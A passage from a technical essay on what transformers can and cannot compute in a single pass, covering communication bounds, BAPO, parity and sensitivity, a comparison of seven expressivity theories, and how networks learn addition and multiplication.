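Nearly all the communication is in step 3, where Alice sends *d* numbers for each of *h* heads, at *p* bits per number. If the transformer always finds the right frequency, Bob learns whether the lists share an item, so *d* · *h* · *p* cannot be much smaller than *k*. The number of different items is limited by both the vocabulary and the length of the list, and the theorem is therefore

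*d* · *h* · *p* ≥ *c* · min(*m*, *n*)

for some constant *c*. It holds whatever the weights are.

With 4,096 dimensions, 32 heads and 16 bits, the left side is about 2.1 million. To keep the length fixed, the proof replaces each item missing from a list with a different filler token, so *k* possible items require 2*k* positions and 3*k* different tokens. The bound would therefore rule out success only for a combined list of more than 4 million tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of more than 6 million. Heads in real models are usually narrower. If each of the 32 heads outputs 128 numbers, the layer carries only about 65,000 bits. The bound then takes effect at about 130,000 tokens and a vocabulary of about 200,000, which is smaller than Gemma 3's vocabulary, but no large language model has just one layer.

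### Deeper networks

The argument does not apply to a two-layer network. In the one-layer network, the final token's query is the same whatever is on Bob's list, so attention cannot search Alice's list for Bob's items. With two layers, each of Bob's items can first attend to any copies of itself on Alice's list, and the final token then only has to detect whether any item found a match.

The same approach works for higher counts. The networks of Behrens and colleagues, which output how often each position's symbol occurs, could serve as the first layer, and the second could attend to the position with the largest count. This takes few dimensions, but the gaps between large counts still shrink. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge that their capacity bound does not extend to deeper networks. A deeper network holds a vector for every position between layers, so the information does not have to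 pass through a single vector.

For networks of any depth they bound the size of the weights instead, much as they did for counting one symbol. Let *u* and *v* again be the symbols with the closest embeddings, at a distance ε. One list has *n* copies of *u*, and the other has *n*/2 copies of each. The right answers are *n* and *n*/2, but the inputs are only ε√(*n*/2) apart. A network that gets both right must therefore have a Lipschitz constant *K* of at least √(*n*/2)/ε. With the earlier limit on how far apart *m* embeddings of length at most *R* can be, this becomes

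*K* ≥ √*n* · (*m*^(1/*d*) − 1) / (2√2 · *R*)

For a million tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000, 4,096 dimensions and *R* = 1, the right side is about 1, so the network would not have to amplify differences. The paper's shortened formula uses *m*^(1/*d*) instead of *m*^(1/*d*) − 1, which makes the requirement look about 350 times stricter. As before, using 2*R* for the distance gives a better bound, *K* ≥ 354 regardless of vocabulary size. A deep network easily exceeds this.

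If *d* = *m*, one layer is enough. Uniform attention produces a histogram, as it does when counting one symbol, and the feed-forward network then picks the largest entry. A network with one hidden layer can do this with on the order of *m*² neurons, or about 16 billion for a vocabulary of 128,000. A deeper feed-forward network can compare entries in pairs and keep the larger of each pair until one remains, using max(*x*, *y*) = *x* + max(0, *y* − *x*). For that vocabulary, this takes 17 rounds and a width proportional to *m*.

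Yehudai and colleagues also trained networks on the task, with three layers, three heads and lists of 50 tokens. The networks barely beat guessing, even with 16 symbols. Some had 64 dimensions, enough for a full histogram, so the failure must lie in the training. Guessing is also hard to beat here. With 50 random draws from 16 symbols, the top count is between 5 and 8 about nine times out of ten, so always answering 6 or 7 gives a small error. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the failure to the need to keep a separate count for every symbol at once, but the two-layer method does not need that, because each position holds only the count of its own symbol.

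### Functions of the whole multiset

The highest frequency in a list is a symmetric function, meaning that it doesn't depend on the order of the items. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, show that no transformer can compute all symmetric functions, even with exact real numbers instead of rounded ones. They believe this is the first proof of any limit on multi-layer softmax transformers with unlimited precision.

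The proof compares a network's VC dimension with the number of different multisets of size *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the network's weights can be set to produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Dooley and colleagues show that for a transformer of fixed size, it grows no faster than *n*⁴. A symmetric function can answer yes or no for each multiset independently, so a network that could compute every symmetric function would need a VC dimension at least as large as the number of multisets.

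| Number of symbols | Multisets of size *n* | For *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | *n* + 1 | 101 |
| 6 | roughly *n*⁵/120 | 96,560,646 |

With six symbols, *n*⁵/120 eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of *n*⁴, so the network cannot compute some symmetric functions. The multiple depends on the size of the network, and for a large model this might only happen at lengths far greater than any real input. The proof also gives no example of such a function.

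With two symbols, however, a single set of weights can compute every symmetric function, given a suitable positional encoding for each function and input length. Only the encoding changes, so it must supply the table of answers. The construction works even for functions that no computer program can compute, so the result has little bearing on what training could find.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) identifies a large class of symmetric functions that transformers can compute for inputs of every length with one set of weights. The class contains every property defined by comparing polynomials in the symbol counts, such as "the square of the number of *a*'s is greater than the number of *b*'s", and any combination of such comparisons using "and", "or" and "not". These transformers need an end marker but no positional encoding or mask.

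The construction multiplies counts by averaging more than once. The string "a a b" has four positions with its end marker, so uniform attention gives a frequency of 2/4 for *a* and 1/4 for *b*. To square the count of *a*, the feed-forward network keeps 2/4 at the positions that hold an *a* and sets the others to 0. The next layer's average is (2/4 + 2/4)/4 = 4/16, which is the count squared divided by the length squared. To give the count of *b* the same denominator, the network keeps 1/4 only at the end marker, which makes the average 1/16. Since 4/16 is greater than 1/16, the string has the property. Each further multiplication takes one more attention layer.

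One attention layer can decide whether any symbol occurs more often than *a*, which only requires comparing counts, and whether some symbol occurs twice, because neither requires multiplication. This does not contradict the capacity bound of Yehudai and colleagues, because the construction gives every symbol its own dimension, so *d* grows with the vocabulary. Parity is outside the class, because a polynomial in one count stops changing sign once the count is large enough and therefore can't track whether the count is odd or even.

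These networks are so powerful that no general method can verify whether a given one with two attention layers accepts any string. Sälzer and colleagues can turn any polynomial equation into a two-layer transformer that accepts a string exactly when the string's symbol counts solve the equation, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

They also trained small networks to decide whether the number of *b*'s is at most the number of *a*'s raised to the power *k*, for *k* from 1 to 5. After training on 500,000 strings of up to 500 symbols, the networks were about 99 percent accurate on new strings of the same lengths and 94 to 97 percent accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols. The higher powers are easier than they look because fewer strings require comparing the two counts. For *k* = 5, every test string with at least four *a*'s meets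 the condition, since four to the fifth power is 1,024 and no test string is that long. The counts only need comparing in strings with three or fewer *a*'s.

### How much information crosses from the earlier to the later part

These results show what some setting of the weights can do, but language models fail at many tasks that are possible in this sense. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Lost in Transmission* that models can accurately pass only a little information from the earlier part of an input to the later part. They formalize this limit as the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

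A BAPO splits the input in two and computes the answer from the whole later part, an *a*-bit summary of the earlier part, and at most *b* tokens from the earlier part. The summary can depend only on the earlier part, as the mask in a language model requires. The choice of tokens may also depend on the later part, but whether a token qualifies can't depend on the other earlier tokens. If more than *b* tokens qualify, the answer must be right whichever *b* of them are passed on. The method must work for every split point, and there is no limit on computation within each part. A task is BAPO-easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

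Set disjointness is easy in this model if each set is a string of bits, with a 1 for every item it contains. Suppose the sets are 1010 and 0011, and the split comes after the first bit of the second set. The part after the split is 011, which represents the third and fourth items. Attention checks those positions in the first set and finds a 1 for the third item, so the sets overlap. One more bit records whether an overlap was already visible before the split. Alice and Bob needed so much communication because the attention in their one-layer network could not depend on Bob's list.

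Majority is hard because the later part could tip the balance either way, so the summary has to include a count. Schnabel and colleagues give these amounts:

| Task | Summary bits that are enough | Tokens | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the item at a given place | 0 | 1 | easy |
| Are two bit strings equal? | 1 | 1 | easy |
| Are two sets, as bit strings, disjoint? | 1 | 1 | easy |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | log₂ *n*, rounded up | 0 | hard |
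| Find an item on list 1 that is not on list 2 | 1 per possible item | 0 | hard as the vocabulary grows |
| Find an item that occurs exactly once | 2 per possible item | 0 | hard as the vocabulary grows |

They also prove that, for the last three tasks, a fixed number of tokens cannot replace a growing summary. Two other hard tasks are reachability, which asks whether a path connects two points in a network of arrows, and triplet matching, which asks whether the last number on a list and two others add up to zero.

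### Tests on language models

Schnabel and colleagues tested two sizes each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, requiring them to answer without written steps. They used input sizes of about 6, 50, 100 and 200, with 100 test cases for each. On the easy tasks, most models' accuracy stayed steady as the inputs grew. On majority, reachability and triplet matching, accuracy was low or fell quickly, and at size 200 no model did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the majority test, the counts of the two digits were as close as possible, 101 to 100 in the longest lists, so a rough estimate was not enough.

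The pattern also appeared in more realistic material. The models were much better at finding the one negative review in a set of hotel reviews than at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive. Letting the models write out their steps in up to about 250 words helped a little on the hard tasks. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such limit, did very well.

Newer models behave similarly. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same three hard tasks at sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 cases per size. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon fell to chance on all three as the inputs grew, but with reasoning it was nearly perfect at every effort level. Even with reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only about 75 percent of the longer majority questions right. Models without reasoning were almost perfect at two BAPO-easy tasks,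 finding the largest number on a list and checking whether two lists are equal.

BAPO predicts fairly well which tasks are hard for a language model in a single pass, but its explanation of why they are hard is less convincing. A majority question about 200 items requires a summary of only eight bits, which fits in a single 16-bit number in the network. For BAPO to explain the failures, a very large model's usable bandwidth would have to be below eight bits, and Schnabel and colleagues say they do not know what would cause such a low limit.

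Their results on comparing lists also fit the theory poorly. Finding an item that is on one list but not the other can take a summary of about 200 bits when there are 200 possible items. That is far more than majority needs, yet accuracy fell less than it did on majority. The researchers suggest that a longer list is an imperfect substitute for a larger vocabulary. The models also did poorly on disjointness with bit strings, even though that task is BAPO-easy. The researchers attribute this to positional encodings, since the model has to match corresponding positions in two long strings.

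Tomlinson and colleagues also found a flaw in the definition of BAPO. If the input contains the same list twice, one part includes a complete copy wherever the input is split. Because computation within each part is unlimited, that part can solve any problem and needs to pass on at most one bit. Taken literally, BAPO implies that pasting a list into a prompt twice makes every question about it easy. Their revised version requires the summary to be computable under the same bandwidth limits, which fixes the flaw without changing how the earlier tasks are classified.

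BAPO also has no proven connection to real transformers. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers trained only on the majority task learn it, so the architecture alone can't explain why much larger language models fail at it.

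## Odd or even: a test of seven theories

Small transformers learn majority but usually fail at parity, although both answers depend only on how many ones a string contains. The tasks differ in how much a single bit matters. Flipping one bit in a string of 100 moves the average by 0.01. The flip seldom changes which symbol is more common, but it always changes whether the number of ones is odd or even.

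### How little one bit can change

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two results about parity. One concerns hard attention, an idealized form in which each head looks only at the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that an adversary can fix a small share of the bits, say 10 percent, so that every head attends to them. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the other bits, however long the string is. In a long enough string, some unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network is wrong about one of the two strings.

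For softmax attention, which real models use, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one symbol before the last changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the string length *n*. The constant depends on the weights. The network's confidence therefore falls towards chance as strings get longer. The network could still be right every time, for instance by giving "odd" a probability of 0.5001 for odd strings and 0.4999 for even ones. A recurrent network avoids this problem because it can store the parity so far and flip it whenever it reads a 1.

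### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer that computes parity for strings of any length. It has two layers, two heads per layer and nine dimensions. A start token occupies position 0, and each position *i* carries the number *i*/*n* and a coordinate that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. Here *n* includes the start token. For the string "1 0 1 1 0", which has three ones, the network works as follows:

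1. A head with uniform attention gives every position the share of ones, *k*/*n*, which is 3/6.
2. The feed-forward network at each position compares *k*/*n* with *i*/*n*. It outputs 1/*n* if they are equal and 0 otherwise, so only position 3 is marked.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive, because the marked position is odd.

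The network turns the count into a position and determines whether that position is odd or even. It was right on every test string, at lengths from 1 to 1,000. But when *n* is even, the final difference is smaller than 2/*n*², so for 99 bits the probability it assigns to the right answer is at most about 0.50005.

Layer normalization can restore the confidence by scaling even a tiny difference up to a standard size. But implementations add a small constant to the divisor so that it is never zero. Chiang and Cholak found that with this constant, confidence again falls towards chance as strings grow.

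They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings. None learned parity, and neither did transformers with many other settings. To see why, they varied the single weight that computes *k*/*n* in their hand-built network. Its correct value is 1, and the error swings rapidly up and down on either side. With 50 ones, for example, a weight of 1.02 marks position 51, which gives the wrong answer, while 1.04 marks position 52, which gives the right one. Training adjusts weights by following the slope of the error, and here the slope gives almost no information about where the solution lies.

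### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer computing parity has that fragility once strings are long enough. They use average sensitivity, the number of bits in a string whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings of that length. For strings of 101 bits, it is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority and 1 for reporting the first bit. For majority it grows only like √*n*, because a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied.

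Suppose a transformer answers +1 or −1, and we shift all its weights, apart from the positional encodings, by a tiny random amount. On long inputs, the average squared change in its output is at least

average sensitivity / *n*

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity the ratio is 1. A network whose output dropped to 0, halfway between the two answers, would change by exactly that much. For majority the ratio approaches 0, so the theorem predicts no such damage.

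The proof starts from the fact that averaging dilutes the effect of each bit. To react strongly to one bit among many, a network needs either large weights or a layer normalization that divides by a very small number. For parity, this amplification must grow with the length of the string. A slight shift in the weights can greatly change the small divisor, removing most of the sensitivity. The solutions are therefore isolated in steep, narrow dips in the error, which researchers call sharp minima. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the feed-forward layer, which must approximate an oscillating function whose curvature increases when the answer depends jointly on more bits.

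Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with the theorem. They trained networks on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured sharpness, which is how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, the error fell suddenly to zero just as sharpness jumped.

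Those runs also show that a network can learn parity at a fixed length through training, but the researchers discarded unsuccessful runs, so the 39 can't be used to estimate how often training succeeds. The theorem is also limited, because it applies only to networks without a mask and describes the shape of the error surface as input length grows without bound, not the path training takes across it.

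### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared sensitivity with six other theories of which tasks are easy or hard in a single pass. Where a theory had no published prediction for a task, they worked one out, in several cases with a new proof.

Two of the theories assume hard attention. With a mask and no positional encodings, hard-attention transformers recognize exactly the star-free languages, which can specify the order of symbols but not whether a count is odd or even. Without a mask, they stay within AC0, the class of shallow circuits without majority gates, whatever positional encodings they use. The third theory places softmax attention within TC0, which adds majority gates.

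The fourth, C-RASP, is a small programming language built around counting. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, and add, subtract and compare such counts. To decide majority, a program counts the *a*'s and the *b*'s and compares the two totals at the end. Every C-RASP program translates into a transformer with uniform attention, so writing a program for a task proves that some transformer can do it. But C-RASP cannot express parity, and it cannot select which positions to read based on the current symbol.

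Massively parallel computation, or MPC, treats the network as many machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds. A task is easy if it needs only a constant number of rounds, however much each machine computes between them. BAPO also limits only communication, from the earlier part of an input to the later part. Sensitivity is the only one of the seven theories that concerns training. It classes a task as hard if average sensitivity grows in proportion to *n*. The researchers count all other tasks as easy, although the theory doesn't rule out that they are hard for other reasons.

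The 19 tasks include parity, majority, looking up an item by its position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in directed graphs. The theories disagree about most of them. The star-free theory classes 8 as easy, while TC0 and MPC class 17 as easy, all but the two path-finding tasks.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the predictions in three ways:

- To test learning from examples, they trained transformers with four layers, 256 dimensions and rotary positional encoding. Training and test inputs had the same size, from 8 to 256, and each network got 2,048 updates on between 256 and 65,536 different examples.
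- To test length generalization, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They tried three network sizes with nine positional encodings, which makes 27 configurations.
- To test pretrained models, they gave tasks of size 8 to 128 to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They turned reasoning off, because the theories describe a single pass. None of these models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

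A task counted as easy if the best run, or the best of the five models, still reached the 90 percent pass mark at the largest size.

### How the theories scored

The table shows how many tasks each theory predicted correctly. The last row is a baseline that predicts every task is hard.

| Theory | Learning from examples | Length generalization | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
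| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP matches more outcomes than any other theory in all three experiments. For small networks trained on one task, it also clearly beats the constant rule. For pretrained models, no theory does as well as calling everything hard. C-RASP's predictions for those models were correct for 11 of the 12 tasks it classed as hard, but for only one of the five it classed as easy.

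Predictions of difficulty were correct more often than predictions of ease in all three settings. Across the seven theories, 34 of 40 predictions of difficulty were correct for learning from examples, compared with 47 of 83 predictions of ease. For length generalization, the figures were 27 of 34 and 33 of 68, and for pretrained models they were 38 of 40 and 11 of 69. These predictions are not independent, since TC0 and MPC predict the same thing for every task.

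This is partly because most tasks turned out to be hard, so "hard" was the better guess. Predictions of difficulty also come true more easily than predictions of success. Even if TC0 permits a task, or C-RASP supplies weights for it, training may not find a solution. A prediction of difficulty comes true if the network fails for any reason, such as its architecture, the training method or too few examples, so a theory can correctly predict failure but be wrong about the cause.

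### Right predictions with the wrong cause

Parity is the clearest case, because it is hard under the star-free theory, AC0, C-RASP and sensitivity, and networks failed at it in all three experiments. Under the first three theories, no transformer of the kind they describe can compute parity for strings of every length. But that limit on expressivity does not explain why the small networks already failed at length 8, where there are only 256 possible strings and a network could store the answers. Each string appeared about 256 times in a training set of 65,536 examples, yet the five networks got only 49.7 to 59.1 percent of a sample of their own training examples right, when guessing gives about 50.

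Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real cause. It is at least a theory about training, but its theorem concerns very long strings and gives no definite prediction for eight bits. Since Hahn and Rofin's networks did fit parity at length 25, the failure at length 8 is probably due in large part to how Altabaa and colleagues set up and trained their networks. They used a mask and rotary encoding, while Hahn and Rofin used learned position vectors and no mask.

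Two easier versions of parity also count against sensitivity as a full explanation. In one, the answer is the parity of two or three bits at fixed positions, which the network has to discover from examples. Networks learned this, but from length 64 on, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. In the other, the input specifies the two or three positions. Average sensitivity is also low in this version because few bits can affect the answer, yet the networks did not learn it.

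A task that involves no counting shows the same mismatch between outcome and explanation. The network gets a list of arrows between points and must determine whether a particular arrow is on it. The task is hard according to C-RASP and the star-free theory, and small networks failed when they learned only from the final answer. The researchers then put the question before the list and labelled every arrow in training as a match or not. The networks solved this version at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87 percent, so they had been capable of the task all along. If the scoring had used this version, C-RASP would have lost a point in the category of learning from examples.

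### Matching brackets

In a correctly nested string such as "( )", each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open. With one type of bracket, checking the nesting is a counting problem. A C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It then checks that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

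Matching two types of bracket takes more than counting. In "( [ [ ] ] )", the second half has to mirror the first, so the network must store the order in which the brackets opened. For *n* opening brackets, that takes about *n* bits, while a fixed number of counts can hold only about log *n* bits. C-RASP can therefore handle two types only when the nesting depth has a fixed limit. All the other theories that apply can handle that case too.

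In the experiments, the networks had to list every token that could legally come next, after the start token and after each bracket. An answer counted as correct only if every list was right, and 256 pairs require 513 lists. Networks solved both versions at every size when nesting was at most four deep and the training and test sizes matched, but with unlimited depth they succeeded only up to 64 pairs.

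Length generalization gave nearly the opposite result. Networks trained on shallow nesting did not generalize to longer strings. With one bracket type and unlimited depth, one network trained on at most 32 pairs was still correct at 256. It had a start token but no positional encoding. The start token gives a network that averages a way to recover absolute counts. The other four runs in that configuration failed, as did all 26 other configurations.

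A network trained on at most 32 pairs succeeded at a size where networks trained on 256 pairs had failed. The networks that failed all used rotary encoding, which is a likelier cause of their failure than the task itself. The star-free theory, AC0 and BAPO each gained a point from that failure, because unlimited nesting is hard under all three. C-RASP lost a point, although its counting method is the best available explanation of the successful run.

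The pretrained models failed all the bracket tasks at 128 pairs. This is weak evidence that they cannot track nesting, since they had to write out 257 lists without a single mistake.

### Majority in small and large models

Small networks learned majority at every size and extended it to longer strings. This contradicts the star-free theory, AC0 and BAPO, which class majority as hard because the models they describe cannot aggregate over a whole input. Unlike hard attention, softmax attention can average over a whole string.

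However, the test did not require an exact count, because the strings were random and one symbol usually led by a clear margin. At 256 bits, exact ties make up 4.98 percent of strings, and a network could pass with 4.75 percent wrong, so it could misjudge nearly every tie. The nearly tied strings that Schnabel and colleagues used were a harder test.

Even on random strings, none of the five pretrained models reached the pass mark at 128 bits, though they had some success on short ones. BAPO's prediction therefore holds for large networks but not for small ones. To explain the difference, Altabaa and colleagues suggest looking at how the large models split text into tokens, their training data, and their learning many tasks at once. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks.

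Rounding could also prevent transformers from computing majority, but probably only on much longer inputs. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, analysed transformers without positional encodings that round after every operation. Rounding eventually stops a long sum from growing. With eight significant binary digits, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Such a network can recognize a string with exactly five *a*'s, but it cannot determine whether *a*'s outnumber *b*'s in strings of every length. With exact arithmetic, it can make this comparison but cannot recognize exactly five *a*'s, because averages keep only proportions. Altabaa and colleagues' small networks learned majority even though part of their training used a 16-bit format.

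### Looking up an item and adding two numbers

C-RASP is most clearly wrong about tasks in which the network has to find one particular item. One such task is to report the symbol at a given position. Another is to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and report the symbol that came after it, so "a b c a" gives "b". C-RASP classes both tasks as hard, but small networks learned both at every size. For the second task, 5 of the 27 configurations also worked on inputs eight times the training length.

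Altabaa and colleagues proved that a C-RASP program, which lacks this kind of search, needs on the order of 2ᵐ/*m* counting operations to retrieve one of 2ᵐ stored items. A single softmax head can do it with *m* + 2 dimensions. For about a million items, the program needs roughly 50,000 operations, while the head needs 22 dimensions.

Pretrained models did badly at finding the symbol at a given position, at least at size 128. The small networks had a separate token for each position and thousands of examples to learn what each one meant. A language model given a plain list and the number 87 has to work out which item is 87th, which amounts to counting.

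The small networks failed at binary addition except on small inputs, and the pretrained models failed at 128 bits. Addition is easy according to AC0, TC0, MPC and sensitivity, but hard according to the star-free theory, C-RASP and BAPO. These predictions are for the slightly different task of checking a proposed sum. In the layout the theories consider, the first number comes before the second, so a program reading left to right must remember the whole first number, which is too much for a fixed set of counts to hold.

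The low sensitivity of addition is misleading because it describes checking a proposed sum, whereas the networks in the experiments had to produce every bit of the answer. Nearly all randomly proposed sums are wrong and usually stay wrong when one bit is flipped, so average sensitivity is close to zero. A network could judge almost all of them correctly by always rejecting them, without being able to add. At larger sizes, the networks' accuracy varied widely from run to run and was still improving with more training data, so here too the difficulty seems to lie in learning the method.

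## Addition and multiplication

Long addition and multiplication contain the counting problems described so far. When adding two numbers, changing the last digit of one can change every digit of the answer. In multiplication, each middle digit of the answer depends on the sum of many small products, and a network that can compute those sums can also count.

### Carries and partial products

In 999 + 1, the ones column adds up to 10, which leaves a 0 and carries a 1 into the tens column. The same happens in the tens and hundreds columns, and the last carry becomes the leading 1 of 1,000. A language model normally writes the leading digit first, so it has to work out every carry before it writes anything.

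Yuan and colleagues explain that carries are awkward for a neural network because its output varies smoothly with its internal values. A carry, however, switches on abruptly when a column total goes from 9 to 10, and a wrong carry can spoil the digits to its left.

In multiplication, each digit of one number meets each digit of the other, which gives 16 partial products for two four-digit numbers. The table works out 4,731 × 2,586 = 12,234,366:

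| Place | Partial products | Total | Total with carry | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1×6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tens | 3×6 + 1×8 | 26 | 26 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 7×6 + 3×8 + 1×5 | 71 | 73 | 3 |
| Thousands | 4×6 + 7×8 + 3×5 + 1×2 | 97 | 104 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | 4×8 + 7×5 + 3×2 | 73 | 83 | 3 |
| Hundred thousands | 4×5 + 7×2 | 34 | 42 | 2 |
| Millions | 4×2 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |

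Four partial products feed the thousands digit directly, and six smaller ones produce the carry of 7 from the hundreds, so the digit depends on 10 of the 16 products. The first and last digits are easier. The ones digit needs only one product, and a rough estimate of the answer is often enough to get the leading digit.

### Where arithmetic lies between AC0 and TC0

A shallow circuit can find all the carries in an addition at once, instead of working column by column. A column creates a carry when its two digits total 10 or more, and passes one on when they total exactly 9. A carry therefore enters a column if some column to its right creates one and every column in between passes it on. In 999 + 1, the ones column creates a carry, and the tens and hundreds columns pass it on. An AND gate can test each possible starting column, and an OR gate combines the results. The circuit's depth stays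 the same however long the numbers are, so adding two numbers is in AC0, the class of shallow circuits without majority gates.

Adding a long list of numbers is not in AC0. The sum of a list of zeros and ones is the number of ones, so a circuit that could add the list could also determine whether most of its entries are ones. AC0 circuits cannot compute this majority function. Multiplication is outside AC0 for the same reason. For example, in 1011 × 1111 = 1,123,221, the middle digit, 3, is the number of ones in 1011. (If there are ten or more ones, extra zeros between the digits keep the column totals from overlapping.) Both tasks are in TC0, which extends AC0 with majority gates.

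This classification predicts little about real models. Adding two numbers, adding a list of numbers and multiplying are all within TC0, so that bound doesn't explain any failure at arithmetic. The stricter AC0 limit, which applies to transformers whose internal numbers have a fixed number of bits, rules out multiplication and adding lists only beyond some unknown length. The small networks of Altabaa and colleagues managed binary addition only on small inputs, even though adding two numbers should be the easiest of the three tasks.

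BAPO, the model that limits how much information crosses from the earlier to the later part of an input, probably also separates the tasks. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) conjectures that adding a list of numbers is hard in this model, again because the sum of a list of zeros and ones would show whether most of them are ones.

### Teaching small networks to add

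Ordinary text does not mark which digits belong to the same column. In "4731+86", the ones digits, 1 and 6, are three characters apart, and that distance changes with the length of the second number. A network that has learned to pair digits in short sums may therefore pair the wrong ones in longer sums.

In *Position Coupling*, Cho and colleagues (2024) gave digits with the same place value, in both numbers and in the answer, the same position number. Transformers they trained on sums of up to 30 digits were nearly perfect on sums of up to 200 digits. They also proved that a transformer with one layer and two heads can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the embedding dimension.

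Position coupling also helped networks multiply a long number by a two-digit one. That task avoids the main difficulty of multiplication, because no column contains more than two partial products. The method requires someone to label the columns in advance, so it doesn't directly apply to a chat model given two numbers within a paragraph.

### Why small networks fail to learn multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers with two layers and four heads on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The numbers were in reverse order, ones digit first, so the network could produce the easy digits before the hard ones. The results depended almost entirely on what the training data and the training objective included:

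| Training | Whole products correct |
|---|---|
| Numbers and answer only | under 1 percent |
| Written steps, removed little by little | 100 percent |
| Numbers and answer, plus a target for the running total | 99 percent |

Under ordinary training, the network got about 81 percent of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. It learned the ones, tens and leading digits early and the hundreds digit later, but it never learned the four digits in between. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

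In the second method, the training examples initially included the steps of long multiplication. The researchers then deleted eight more tokens of those steps in each round of training, until only the two numbers and the answer remained. By then the network could do the whole calculation internally.

The model's attention patterns show roughly how it multiplies. Each head in the first layer attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at some position in the text. Heads in the second layer then collected the information needed for the next digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit of 4,731 × 2,586, they would need 7×6, 3×8 and 1×5, together with the products from lower decimal places that determine the carry.

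The running total in the third method is the "total with carry" column in the table above. During training, a linear readout had to predict this number from the second layer's attention at each digit of the answer. With this extra target, the same two-layer design learned multiplication, so the earlier failure came from the training rather than the architecture. Ordinary training had reached weights that handled the outer digits, and from there it had no way to improve the middle ones.

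Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers have trouble learning long-range dependencies, in which an output depends on several distant inputs together. Their experiment supports this for small networks trained from scratch. It is weaker evidence about large models, since Bai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters reached 95 percent accuracy.

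*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication has no inherent long-range dependencies, and that they come from writing the numbers in a single line. If the partial products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This fits the success of position coupling, which also restores the columns. But a language model receives its numbers in a single line, so it still has to learn which digits to combine.

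### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Large models learn to add small numbers in a single pass without any of this help. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "36+59=". They replaced parts of the model with an approximation made of 30 million features, which are units that respond to recognizable patterns, and mapped how the features influence one another. They found two main paths running in parallel:

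- The approximate path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
- The last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrives at a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate of 92 is enough to rule out 85 and 105, so no separate step handles the carry.

The model uses the same last-digit feature well outside arithmetic problems, such as when it completes the citation "Polymer, 36, 837" with the year 1995. The journal's volume number ends in 6 and the year before its founding ends in 9, so their sum, the publication year, ends in 5. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps produce the last digit and is not just active at the same time.

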